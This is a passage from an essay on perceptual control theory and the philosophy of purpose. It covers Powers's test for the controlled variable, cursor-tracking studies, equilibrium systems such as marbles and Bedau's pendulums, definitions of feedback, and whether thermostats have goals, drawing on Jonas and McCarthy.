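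Powers and colleagues called the compromise a virtual reference level, because an observer would think that someone was aiming for the centre. As long as both people have strength to spare, they resist the wind together. But if neither can exert more than 40 degrees' worth of effort, both are already pushing as hard as they can, and a wind that would move an undriven car 17 centimetres moves this one just as far. With a single driver, it would have moved about half a centimetre.

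Two control loops in one person can also conflict, and Powers and his co-authors used this to explain why willpower often fails. If someone forces their behaviour towards one of two conflicting goals, the error in that goal's loop shrinks and its output falls, while the error in the other loop grows and its output rises. They concluded that a lasting solution has to change one of the loops or its goal, because changing only the behaviour that both loops influence leaves the conflict in place.

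### Reorganisation and the highest goals

The hierarchy can correct errors but cannot by itself acquire a new skill, so the 1960 paper added a separate system that rewires the hierarchy by trial and error, an idea close to Ashby's ultrastability. This system monitors bodily conditions, such as those connected with hunger, and compares them with inherited reference values. The larger the error, the faster it makes random changes to the nervous system. When a change reduces the error, the rewiring slows down, so the new arrangement tends to last.

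The rewiring can also change what the person perceives, as when someone suddenly sees a pattern in familiar facts. Powers and colleagues did not know whether the rewiring spreads through the whole brain or concentrates where the errors are. Rewiring everything at once would destroy skills that already worked, as it did in the homeostat. They suggested that conscious attention marks the loops that are open to change, but offered no mechanism for choosing the right ones.

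Powers also uses this system to explain where the highest reference values come from. Every other loop receives its reference value from the loop above it, so the values at the top need another source. In 1960 he and his co-authors said that random activity or the rewiring system sets them. In a 1973 paper Powers argued that a person's highest learned goals persist because acting on them keeps certain inherited quantities near their reference values. He identified these quantities with Ashby's essential variables. A person might learn to value honesty, for example, if living by it had this effect. Natural selection could account for the inherited values without anyone having chosen them.

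This ends the regress, and it keeps the goal in the organism's present structure, though evolution and learning put it there. But Powers thought the inherited values probably covered far more than food and water, and he would not rule out even self-fulfilment. Without limits on what may count as an inherited value, the theory can explain any ambition by supposing an inherited value that the ambition serves.

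## Finding out what a system controls

We can't look inside a cat and observe its reference value for catching mice, so Powers needed a way to discover from outside what a system controls. He adapted one from engineers, who check a control system by disturbing it. His followers call it the test for the controlled variable. It relies on a basic property of feedback loops, which is that if a system controls a variable, a disturbance that should change that variable will hardly change it.

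### Rubber bands and coins

Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, describes a version that two people can try at a table. They knot two identical rubber bands together, and each hooks a finger through one end. One of them, the controller, keeps the knot over a dot on the table. The other, the experimenter, moves the opposite end about. An experimenter who did not know the controller's aim could discover it in six steps:

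1. Guess what the controller is holding steady. Here the guess is the distance between the knot and the dot.
2. Work out how a disturbance would change that distance if nobody resisted. If the controller's finger stays still, the knot moves half as far as the experimenter's finger, so a pull of 15 centimetres should move it 7.5.
3. Apply the disturbance, slowly enough for the controller to keep up.
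4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the knot moves 7.5 centimetres, the guess is wrong. If it hardly moves, something is cancelling the pull.
5. Check that the controller's own action and senses do the cancelling. The controller's finger should move back as far as the experimenter's. A piece of cardboard that hides the knot should ruin the performance, while one that hides only the experimenter's hand should make no difference.
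6. If the guess fails, revise it and start again. If it survives, try other disturbances.

Runkel points out that a steady knot does not prove control, since something simpler may be holding it in place. But he takes a knot that moves exactly as physics predicts as proof that nobody is controlling it. This inference holds only for disturbances the system can handle. If the experimenter jerks the band faster than the controller can react, the knot will jump even though the controller is still trying to hold it.

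Runkel's other game shows how easily an experimenter can guess wrong. The controller lays out four coins according to a secret rule, and the experimenter moves one. The controller corrects the move if it breaks the rule and otherwise says "no error". The experimenter keeps moving coins until able to produce three moves that the controller will correct and three that the controller will leave alone. An experimenter may be sure the rule is a geometrical shape when the controller is keeping the coins in order of date.

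People who can only watch do much worse. In *Control blindness* (2017), Willett, Marken and colleagues showed viewers a 32-second video of the rubber-band task, with pens in the loops so that both people's movements left lines on a whiteboard. None of the 102 viewers in the first study worked out that the person on the left was keeping the knot over a dot. In an online study, 13% of 203 newcomers did. Others thought the person was drawing a map of Crete or two boxing kangaroos. Asking viewers to watch the knot hardly helped, as 5 out of 40 were right, compared with 4 out of 39 who watched the pen.

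### Tracking a cursor

Most of the evidence for Powers's theory comes from tracking tasks on a screen. In the basic task, which Powers published in 1978, the participant moves a handle to keep a cursor on a fixed mark. A computer also pushes the cursor, and the participant sees only the combined effect of the push and the handle.

In one of these experiments the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved the first and third cursors one way and the second and fourth the other way, so every hand movement affected all four. The participant chose one cursor and held it steady. *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach* (Parker, 2018) reports that Powers scored each cursor by comparing its movement with the movement expected if nobody had been controlling it. A score near 0 means no control, and a more negative score means better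 control. The chosen cursor scored between −4 and −9 and the others between −1 and 1, so the scores showed which of the hand's four effects was intended.

The controlled variable can also be a relationship. Marken gave participants a paddle for each of two cursors and asked them to keep an equal distance between those cursors and a third that they could not influence. The distances scored about −11, while the positions of the two cursors scored only about −1. In a later experiment, participants kept a cursor level with a moving target, and Marken used the test to choose between two descriptions of what they controlled. He varied the sideways gap between cursor and target. If people control the vertical distance, the gap should not matter. If they control the angle of the line from cursor to target, a wider gap should make them less accurate, because the same vertical error then produces a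 smaller angle. Accuracy fell as the gap widened, and a simulated loop that controlled the angle matched participants better than one that controlled the distance.

*Nature of Control*, Marken's online version of the basic task, shows why an experimenter should not assume what a participant's goal is. A participant who deliberately keeps the cursor an inch to the right of the target has a large average error by the usual measure. But the cursor still moves far less than the disturbance would have moved it, so the participant is controlling it well, only with a different reference value.

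### Why good control hides causes

In these experiments the cursor's movements hardly correlate with those of the hand, even though the cursor is the participant's only source of information about what to do. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) reproduced the effect with a simulated loop that ran for 1,000 seconds against a smoothly varying disturbance. The table shows the simulated results beside the human ones from Parker's review and Marken's demonstration.

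| Pair | Actual link | People | Simulated loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor and hand | each directly drives the other | 0 to 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and cursor | the disturbance directly drives the cursor | very low | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and hand | only through the cursor | about −0.98 | −0.999 |

The only strong correlation is between the disturbance and the hand movements, which have no direct link. The hand movements nearly cancel the disturbance, so the two mirror each other, and the cursor shows only the small part of the disturbance that the loop has not yet corrected.

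In the simulation, the output *O* changes at a rate proportional to the error. With a reference value of zero, the perception *P* is therefore proportional to the output's rate of change, with the sign reversed. Over a run from time *a* to time *b*, the average product of *O* and its rate of change is

(*O*(*b*)² − *O*(*a*)²) / 2(*b* − *a*).

The average product of an output and its rate of change is zero if the output ends where it began, and it shrinks towards zero over a long run as long as the output stays within limits. The same is true of the average rate of change, so the correlation between the output and its rate of change vanishes. At half-tide, for example, the water is sometimes rising fast and sometimes falling fast, so its height does not indicate how fast it is rising.

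Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, draws a bolder conclusion from the human results, arguing that the cursor could not be the cause of the hand's movements. When people tracked the same disturbance twice, their hand movements were nearly identical on the two runs, but the cursor's movements were not alike. This goes too far, because in Kennaway's simulation the equations make the perception drive the output, and the correlation is still missing. The human results do count against the model Marken was attacking, a one-way chain from cursor to hand.

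Kennaway mainly criticises methods that infer causes from observations alone. Many of them assume faithfulness, which means roughly that causally linked variables are also statistically related. The assumption fails when two influences cancel exactly. Its defenders usually say this would be a rare coincidence, but the purpose of a control system is to produce that cancellation. Collecting more data or changing the loop's gain does not restore the missing correlation. Kennaway argues that his data would fit a causal diagram, but the wrong one.

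More recent work on causal methods takes up part of this point. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) calls such cancellations a long-standing obstacle. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that cancellations are "very likely" in practice because both living things and machines contain control systems. In their example, gene A affects gene C directly and also through gene B, and the two effects cancel, so switching off A leaves C unchanged. If an experimenter first holds B fixed and then switches off A, C changes, which reveals A's direct effect. The experimenter does the same thing in the test for the controlled variable by covering the knot. The method in *Relaxing Faithfulness* assumes that causes never run in a circle, so it doesn't yet cover feedback loops.

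Measuring the flow of information does not solve the problem either. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) describes two controllers that pass exactly the same amount of information from sensor to memory to action. One acts on its memory and the other does the reverse. Without noise, the first always succeeds at the task and the second always fails, like a thermostat wired backwards. To tell them apart, an investigator has to specify separately what counts as success. In Powers's test, the investigator does this by guessing the controlled variable.

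### How closely a simulated loop matches a person

Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity and parameter consistency*, asked whether a simulated loop can capture lasting characteristics of an individual. Twenty adults used a joystick to follow a target that moved up and down unpredictably. Each did 30 one-minute runs in one session and 15 more a week later, with a new target path every time. The simulated loop's adjustable numbers were its gain, its delay, a damping constant that made earlier output fade, and a reference value for the distance between cursor and target.

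All four numbers were stable, with consistency scores ranging from 0.88 for the damping constant to 0.98 for the gain, where 1 is perfect. The reference values also differed from person to person, although everyone was told to keep the cursor on the target. Parker and colleagues then fitted a loop to each person's first 15 runs and used it to predict the later ones. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual cursor positions, as a percentage of the target's range.

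| Loop fitted to | Later runs on the same day | Runs a week later |
|---|---|---|
| the same person | 2.05% | 1.82% |
| the other participants | 2.11% | 1.91% |

The loop fitted to each person predicted that person better than loops fitted to others did, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Parker and colleagues suggest that practised people converge on one good way of doing the task. The targets were also slow, and each participant worked at a difficulty that had kept the cursor within 3% of the target in practice runs. A simulated cursor that sat on the target would therefore have been nearly as close to the person's cursor as the fitted loops were. The stability of the numbers is better evidence that the loop describes individuals than the accuracy of its predictions is.

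*A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory in tracking studies* (2020) covers 13 studies with 53 participants. It found good evidence that people act against disturbances and keep to reference values of their own. Parker's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the review, gives correlations of 0.961 to 0.999 between simulated and real cursor movements. In five of the studies, the only participant was one of the authors. Most studies reported the fit only for the runs used to adjust the loop. In the strongest tests of prediction over time, W. T. Bourbon and colleagues fitted loops to five people and tested them again a year later, and Bourbon repeated the test on himself after five years. The correlations were about 0.98.

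Correlations this high are weaker evidence for a model than they seem. In the task with an invisible disturbance, the correlation between the hand and the disturbance is about −0.98. A formula that just reversed the disturbance would therefore correlate with the hand at about 0.98, without containing a reference value, a delay or anything else about the person. Parker argues more generally that a model may fit well only because the person tracks well.

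Experiments are more useful when the rival explanations predict different behaviour. In a 1989 experiment, Marken and Powers reversed the effect of the handle on the cursor during a run. For about half a second the cursor moved further and further from the target, and then the participants reversed their movements and regained control. A control loop should lose control in this way when its feedback suddenly becomes positive, but to recover, it needs something outside the loop to change the sign of its feedback, as in Ashby's homeostat.

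### Rival explanations of the same data

Engineers had modelled people as feedback loops well before 1978. In 1967, Duane McRuer and Henry Jex described pilots and other operators with the crossover model. In this model, the operator adapts to the machine so that, near the frequency where the loop gain falls to one, the two together behave like a simple integrator with a delay. The simulated loop in the 2017 study is also an integrator with a delay, apart from its damping and adjustable reference value. Good fits in tracking tasks therefore support feedback models in general but cannot show that Powers's version is right. His distinctive claims are that the reference value comes from inside the person and that loops set one another's reference values.

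Powers's supporters have mostly compared their loops with models that have no feedback, which fail as soon as an unseen disturbance moves the cursor. Parker found that two of the three studies making this comparison had not specified the rival model in enough detail. He also notes that most current theories of movement combine feedback with prediction. In one of them, optimal feedback control, the brain estimates a limb's present position from delayed signals and from the predicted effects of its own commands, then makes the corrections that best serve the task. Like Powers's loops, this model corrects errors, so it too predicts that the hand will oppose the disturbance.

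Prediction matters most when the target's path repeats. People follow an unpredictable target with a delay of roughly 0.2 to 0.45 seconds, but they can follow a regular one with no delay. A basic feedback loop with a realistic delay always lags behind. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control of motion-extrapolated position*, reply that the brain needs no predictive model of the world if the target's speed shifts where people see it. If the signals arrive 0.2 seconds late and the target moves at 10 centimetres a second, shifting its perceived position 2 centimetres forward keeps the loop on target. People would then still be controlling a perception, although an opponent could fairly call the shift a small prediction inside that perception.

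The psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke objected in 2003 that the theory misdescribes human motivation. They argued that people not only reduce the gap between their goals and their performance but also create new gaps by setting harder goals once they have met the old ones, whereas a system that merely corrects errors would come to rest. Powers's hierarchy can explain this behavior. If a runner wants to see herself improving, a higher loop will keep raising the reference value for her speed, and every increase creates an error for the loop below. This explanation is coherent, but it needs evidence that the runner really controls the higher variable.

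Few people have tested for such variables. Marken describes a 1999 study in which Richard Robertson and colleagues accurately predicted which descriptions of themselves people would reject as inconsistent with their self-image. He takes this as evidence that people control a perception of themselves, but under most theories people would reject descriptions they think are false. Powers devised a sharper test in 1992. The screen showed the name of a US president, and a disturbance kept changing it to an earlier or later one. Participants had to move a handle the right way to bring back the original name, which required remembering the order of the presidents. This shows that people can control something more abstract than a position on a screen, but not that one loop sets the goals of another. There is even less evidence on learning. None of the 13 tracking studies simulated the random rewiring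 that Powers called reorganisation.

### The cat, the thermostat and the marble

Moving the smell of mice to another hole would help to show whether Scheffler's cat was waiting for a mouse or for cream. The test also checks whether the cat defends its position. An experimenter can move the cream to see whether the cat shifts, or lift the cat away to see whether it returns. If the cat ignores the cream, returns to the hole and follows the smell when that moves, it is controlling its position relative to the smell.

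Some descriptions of what a system controls will fit its responses to every disturbance tried so far. In the coin game, one player may call the pattern a Z and the other an N. Runkel's imagined observer says that they are doing the same thing and that the name does not matter. This is reasonable if the two descriptions predict the same response to every possible move. If they predict different responses to a move nobody has made, the players may have different goals, and more probing could reveal the difference.

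Goals that a system fails to reach are a harder problem for the test, which can detect goals only where action has some success. On Powers's theory, a thermostat with a broken furnace still has a goal, its reference value, but the room cools as if nothing were resisting, so the test finds no control. The test also misses the cat's wish for a mouse that never comes, which the theory counts as a goal.

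A working thermostat passes the test. Critics say that no special test is needed, since one can turn on a heater near the sensor and watch the furnace cut back. Marken answers that a humidity controller that used its furnace to dry the air would do the same, because the extra heater dries the air too. To tell them apart, one can add moisture without changing the temperature, which will make the humidity controller run its furnace harder but will not affect the thermostat.

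The test can also show that a system controls something other than the obvious variable. Kennaway describes a candle beside a thermostat, which leaves the thermostat no warmer but makes the rest of the room colder. If the candle keeps the air at the sensor 2 degrees warmer than the air elsewhere, a thermostat set to 20° will hold the sensor near 20° and let the room fall to about 18°. The controlled variable is the temperature at the sensor, which normally matches the room's.

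Whether a marble in a bowl appears to be controlled depends on what the experimenter counts as "nothing opposing". A steady push would send the marble rolling away on a flat table but moves it only a little in the bowl, which looks like control. If the prediction includes the slope of the bowl, however, the marble moves exactly as predicted. Kennaway proposes using the pattern of the data to distinguish the marble from a control system. The marble's displacement and the restoring force both grow in proportion to the push, whereas the error in his simulated loop vanishes once a steady push has lasted long enough. But a plain proportional heater behaves like the marble in this respect, because its remaining error grows with the cold it has to offset.

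The fifth step of the test gives a clearer answer. If someone covers the thermostat's sensor with insulation, the room and the furnace remain but the control fails. The bowl and the marble have no sensor to cover, because the slope returns the marble without detecting where it is. Kennaway adds that a control system uses a source of energy to oppose disturbances, which rules out both the marble and a nail that holds something in place.

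## Marbles and pendulums: telling goal-seeking from settling down

A marble in a bowl is plastic in Nagel's sense, because it reaches the bottom from many starting points, and persistent, because it rolls back after any push that doesn't throw it out. Yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. A pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind raises the same difficulty. Both are equilibrium systems, which return to a resting state or a regular cycle after a push. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, called this difficulty the equilibrium problem. Some equilibrium systems, such as the one that keeps blood at about 90% water, do seem goal-directed, so a good definition has to include those and exclude the marble.

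The 1943 definition of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow excludes a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The marble's behaviour is passive, because whoever pushes it up the side supplies the energy that brings it back, and no signal about its distance from the bottom controls its motion. The energy condition alone is a weak test for goal-seeking, so the definition has to rely mostly on the error signal. Perry's candle flame burns its own wax and also recovers its shape after a gust, and in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener themselves counted a compass needle as purposeful.

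Sommerhoff required that the action and the circumstances be able to vary independently. In a given bowl, a marble's position determines the force on it, so a marble left of the centre is always pushed to the right. If the bowl is turned upside down, a marble in the same position is pushed to the left instead. The marble therefore meets Sommerhoff's definition if the bowl's shape counts as the mechanism that matches force to position, but not if the shape counts as part of the fixed background.

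Nagel saw that the marble passes his tests of plasticity and persistence, so he borrowed Sommerhoff's condition to exclude it. The condition requires that, within certain limits, the value of one variable at a given moment be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Okasha finds this requirement "somewhat obscure", though its point is to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law.

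### Letting the marble in

In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) claimed that every isolated system that obeys unchanging laws will develop "organisms" adapted to their "environments". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reprints the core of the argument. Systems in general go to equilibrium, and most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system passes from many possible states to a few. It leaves some states and keeps others, which Ashby regarded as selection in a purely objective sense. He concluded that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". On this view, a marble that could have started anywhere in the bowl selects the bottom.

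Ashby's illustration was a computer whose memory starts with random digits from 0 to 9. The machine repeatedly takes two digits, multiplies them and writes the last digit of the product over the first one. An odd product needs two odd digits, so even digits gradually replace odd ones. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 27 have a product that ends in 0 and only 4 have a product that ends in 1. A 0 never changes, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0, so zeros eventually fill the memory. Ashby described them as the form best suited to survive in that world. He thought life on earth had been inevitable for a similar reason, given so large a system and billions of years.

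Ashby did not conclude that systems organise themselves. The notes in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* explain that he meant a system's organisation to be the rule that takes each state to the next. If the rule seems to change with the state, there is a fuller rule that includes those changes and stays the same. If something outside the system changes the rule, the system has not organised itself. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of the 1962 paper, applies this to the homeostat, attributing its rewiring to its random switches rather than to any innate tendency to change.

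Ashby's argument helps explain how self-sustaining things can appear without a designer, but it does not separate them from things that merely last. Gas in a sealed flask settles into an even spread, and by this standard the even spread is adapted to the flask. Nagel objected that if nearly every process were goal-directed, the concept would be superfluous. Bedau adds that broken systems would count as having the wrong goals. If a furnace fails in winter, the room settles at the outdoor temperature and returns to it after every disturbance, so the outdoor temperature would become the heating system's goal.

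Tugby mentions a milder version, in which the marble is goal-directed, but less so than a homing missile, since plasticity and persistence come in degrees. However, degrees of plasticity do not follow the intended ranking. Water that runs off the land almost anywhere in a river basin flows toward the sea, and when a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills over. Water can reach the sea from a far wider range of starting points than a missile can reach its target.

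One could also say that an equilibrium system has a goal when people take an interest in the state it returns to. Bedau rejects this because there would then be no goal-directed systems without humans, and because undiscovered species have goals that nobody takes an interest in. Besides, caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not give the marble a goal.

### Bedau's pendulums

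Nagel did not make clear which variables must be independent, so Bedau tries several readings. The simplest is that at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum but allows one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. It also allows a pendulum that hangs from a balloon, because air pressure determines how high the balloon floats and gravity weakens slightly with height. Most real pendulums meet the condition too, since air resistance and other independent influences affect them.

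The temperature and the air pressure do not help bring the bob back, however. Only gravity does, whereas the kidneys and the muscles both restore the water content of the blood. One could therefore require a goal-directed system to have two independent restoring forces. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to its lowest point, but adding the magnet does not give the pendulum a goal.

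Also requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, since gravity and magnetism are not, but it would exclude the blood system too, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water in the blood and not to each other. If a shared cause counted as coordination, the blood system would qualify, but so would the pendulum, because the position of the bob influences both gravity's pull along its path and the magnet's.

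Bedau next considers requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing forces. In all his pendulums the restoring forces depend on the disturbance, so this condition excludes them. It also excludes nearly everything that is goal-directed, because persistence means matching the compensation to the disturbance. The kidneys, for example, must remove more water after someone drinks a litre of it.

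Andrew Woodfield had made this objection, and Nagel replied in 1977 that disturbing and restoring forces must be independent *apart from* the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was Watt's governor. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, and no law of nature links the two until the governor is connected. Bedau answers that if the bowl is shattered, the marble no longer returns, so the balance of forces in the intact system also depended on how the system was built.

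Lifting the marble out and setting it on the table has the same effect as shattering the bowl, but leaves both objects whole. This answers a possible objection from Nagel, that disconnecting a governor leaves a whole governor and a whole engine while shattering a bowl destroys it. Nagel acknowledged another weakness in the condition. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Suppes explains that the variables have to be independent only as far as known laws of nature go. He quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalls that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Nagel left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

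The last condition in the sequence comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick. It requires that the causal connection between disturbing and restoring variables not be simple and direct. Bedau responds with an absurd machine:

- A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet.
- This whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another one.
- Everything sits in a chamber without gravity, and a waterfall far away drives the generator that powers the magnet.
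- The temperature in the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band, depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau thinks that the connections are now as indirect as anyone could ask and that the machine still has no goal.

This counterexample is weaker than the others. The bridge and the waterfall affect how the pendulum swings, but they are not on the path from a disturbance to its correction. If someone pushes the bob aside, the magnet pulls it back as directly as gravity pulls back an ordinary bob. To make the correction indirect, an engineer could add a sensor that measures the bob's position and a circuit that adjusts the current in the magnet. The result would be a control system, and there would be about as much reason to say it has a goal as to say a thermostat does.

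Each step in the sequence also depends on the reader agreeing that the latest pendulum has no goal. Nearly everyone agrees about a marble, but there is less agreement about a magnet that senses and corrects. Okasha observes that philosophers in this debate assumed they knew which things were goal-directed, and he doubts that goal-directedness is a natural kind, a class that exists in nature whatever people think.

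### Value as the missing ingredient

Bedau argues that a goal-directed system's behaviour must be of value to something. Hunting for grubs is good for a woodpecker, and a steady speed is good for the people who use a steam engine, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anyone.

Bedau tests the idea with cases in which the marble's behaviour is of value to something. In one, a creature keeps its balance by keeping a marble-like organ at the bottom of a bowl-like one. Many crustaceans have a similar organ, a small sac in which grains press on sensory hairs, allowing the animal to sense which way is down. In the other, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases, the marble moves as it did before, but its behaviour now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau denies that this is only because the marble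 has become part of a more complex system. A solar system with many planets and moons may contain simple equilibrium systems without anything in it having a goal.

On this account, something is good for a plant if it promotes the plant's own interests, which do not depend on anyone else's valuing the plant. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but it has no interests, so the water is not good for it. Bedau treats value as necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness. He adds that the behaviour need not actually be of value, since a suitable person may only have believed or intended that it would be.

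An obvious objection is that values are not part of the physical world. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott wrote that if all consciousness vanished, there would be no good or evil, only events. Bedau replies that his theory links purposes to values without settling what values are, so if values are projections of human feeling, purposes are too. He adds that his theory needs only the idea of benefit, not justice or moral rightness, and that investigators can find out whether water makes a plant healthier.

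A second objection is that the theory is circular. Many philosophers, perhaps starting with Aristotle, have explained a thing's good by its natural end, and Bedau explains its end by its good. He answers that one can reject the Aristotelian view of value, and that two ideas can illuminate each other even if neither is more basic. That is a fair defence of the theory as philosophy, but it abandons the cyberneticians' aim of explaining purpose in terms of something else. Bedau also relies on a difference between plants and whirlpools that he leaves to a theory of value to explain.

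The marble organ also has a simpler explanation. The creature senses where the marble is and shifts its weight to bring it back, so the marble has become the sensor in a feedback loop. Bedau's solar system has no such loop, so comparing the two does not show that value makes the difference. A better test would be a system with feedback but no benefit, such as a solar panel that keeps using light sensors to turn towards the sun for years after its owners have abandoned it. Bedau could say that its owners once intended it to be useful, but then its goal would depend on its history and not on what it does now.

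### What counts as feedback

Bedau says little about feedback. He concentrates on definitions based on behaviour, and remarks in a note that those based on internal structure, such as the 1943 one, face similar difficulties. Tugby thinks that marbles and pendulums are clearly not feedback mechanisms, so requiring negative feedback avoids the counterexamples.

Feedback does not clearly separate the marble from a goal-seeking machine. The usual definition, that a system's output affects its own later input, also covers the marble, since its position determines the force on it and the force changes its position. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, complained that nobody had examined the concept properly. Taylor and Scheffler had attacked the 1943 paper for treating objects as black boxes and for its use of the word "teleological", but they and the paper's defenders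 had all accepted "feedback" largely on intuition.

The equations don't settle the matter either. Take the room with a loop gain of 9 and a dial setting of 20°. Now remove the heater and build the room over a large pool of water that stays at 20°, with a floor that lets through nine times as much heat per degree as the walls and roof. In both rooms, if *D* is the outdoor temperature and *c* is a constant that depends on the room, the temperature *T* changes at the rate

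*c* × [(*D* − *T*) + 9 × (20 − *T*)].

Both rooms settle at the same temperature in any given weather and recover from a blast of cold air along the same curve, but only one has a control loop. The other just settles, as a marble does.

The temperature difference itself drives heat through the floor, so the pool must be warmer than the room. In the heated room, the temperature difference instead controls the release of energy from a separate store, which can be a tank of cold oil.

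In 1970 the historian of technology Otto Mayr proposed a more exact definition of feedback control. On his definition, a feedback control system carries out commands by keeping a variable at the commanded value despite disturbances. It must have a closed loop with negative feedback, and a sensor or comparator that is physically distinguishable from the rest of the system. Parsons (1981), in *The Logic of Concepts*, discusses these conditions and argues that people learn the concept from accepted examples, not from a definition. For a theory of purpose, the main difficulty is the reference to commands, since a command already involves somebody's purpose.

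Describing control as keeping a variable constant does not help distinguish goal-seeking from settling down. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that typical feedback and homeostatic mechanisms do not keep variables constant. A proportional heater, for instance, works only because the room's temperature can depart from the setting.

The definition that survives combines two conditions. The response must match the circumstances over some range, as Sommerhoff required, and it must do so by controlling energy from a separate store. These conditions exclude the marble and all of Bedau's pendulums, but include responses without a feedback loop, such as a snake's strike or the heater that senses only the outdoor temperature. But at least one natural object, the sun, meets both conditions without seeming to have a goal. If fusion in its core speeds up slightly, the core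 expands and cools, and fusion slows down again. The core's temperature thus controls the release of energy from the sun's store of hydrogen and keeps that release steady.

| Case | Response matches the circumstances | Controls energy from a separate store | Distinguishable sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | yes | no | no |
| Room over a warm pool | yes | no | no |
| Doorbell | no, it rings the same for everyone | yes | yes |
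| The sun | yes | yes | no |
| Heater that reads the outdoor temperature | yes | yes | yes |
| Snake's strike | yes | yes | yes |

Mayr's requirement of a distinguishable part excludes the sun, because the gas that responds to the temperature is the same gas that burns. Animals meet the requirement, because Mayr asked for a sensor *or* a comparator, and animals have nerve cells that respond to temperature. The dispute over whether the brain also compares body temperature with a set value does not affect this.

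## The thermostat: does it have a purpose, and whose?

A household thermostat is a harder case than a marble in a bowl. It has a sensor, a reference value and negative feedback, and it controls a furnace with its own fuel supply, so it meets the cybernetic definitions without relying on a loophole. Yet most people would find it silly to say that it wants a warm room. The definitions may be too weak, or the thermostat may have a very modest goal and the claim may sound silly only because "wants" implies much more.

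### Serving a purpose and having one

One answer is that the thermostat's goal belongs to whoever set the dial. Nahas traces the idea behind this answer to Aristotle and Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which comes from its maker or user, whereas an organism's own activity seems to be directed towards its growth and survival. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one.

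Jonas imagined a human pilot steering a torpedo into a ship. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is only an instrument. If a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder replaces the pilot, it is one more mechanical part with no purpose of its own, and Jonas saw no reason why the torpedo as a whole should acquire one. The purpose stays with the people who want the ship sunk. Jonas allowed that animals may need feedback to act purposefully, but denied that feedback is enough, because an animal hunts out of a need for food and a torpedo loses nothing if it misses.

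The usual reply is that a weapon can pursue something its designer never meant it to. During the Second World War, German submarine crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing an acoustic torpedo, in case it turned back towards the noise of their own propellers. To predict where such a torpedo will go, one has to know what sounds it homes on, and knowing what its designers wanted does not help.

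This is a good reply to the claim that a torpedo's goal is just its designer's purpose at a distance, because something in the torpedo picks out the target and can pick the wrong one. But the reply doesn't answer Jonas's point about need, since it makes no difference to the torpedo which vessel it hits. Nahas defends a similar position today, arguing that a goal must originate in an agent and that artifacts' functions depend on agents' activities. On that view, 20° is the householder's goal, and the thermostat only carries it out.

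### Three beliefs and one goal

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", credited the thermostat itself with both a goal and beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

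McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the dial setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He does not ascribe to it any beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints an anecdote in which the philosopher John Searle asks McCarthy what his thermostat believes, and McCarthy names the same three beliefs.

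McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and said that he was partly trying to provoke. His better example was the heating in his own house, which had several thermostats. When it became too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. Describing the thermostats in terms of beliefs helped him list the possible faults without tracing the wiring. The same description also applies to thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

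The word "OK" does not specify the reference value, however. Suppose the room is at 19.5° and the dial is at 20°, so the thermostat "believes" the room is OK. If someone turns the dial down to 18°, the thermostat "believes" the room is too hot, although the room has not changed. McCarthy also considered a version in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he left open which version was better. In both versions, a person changes the standard by turning the dial.

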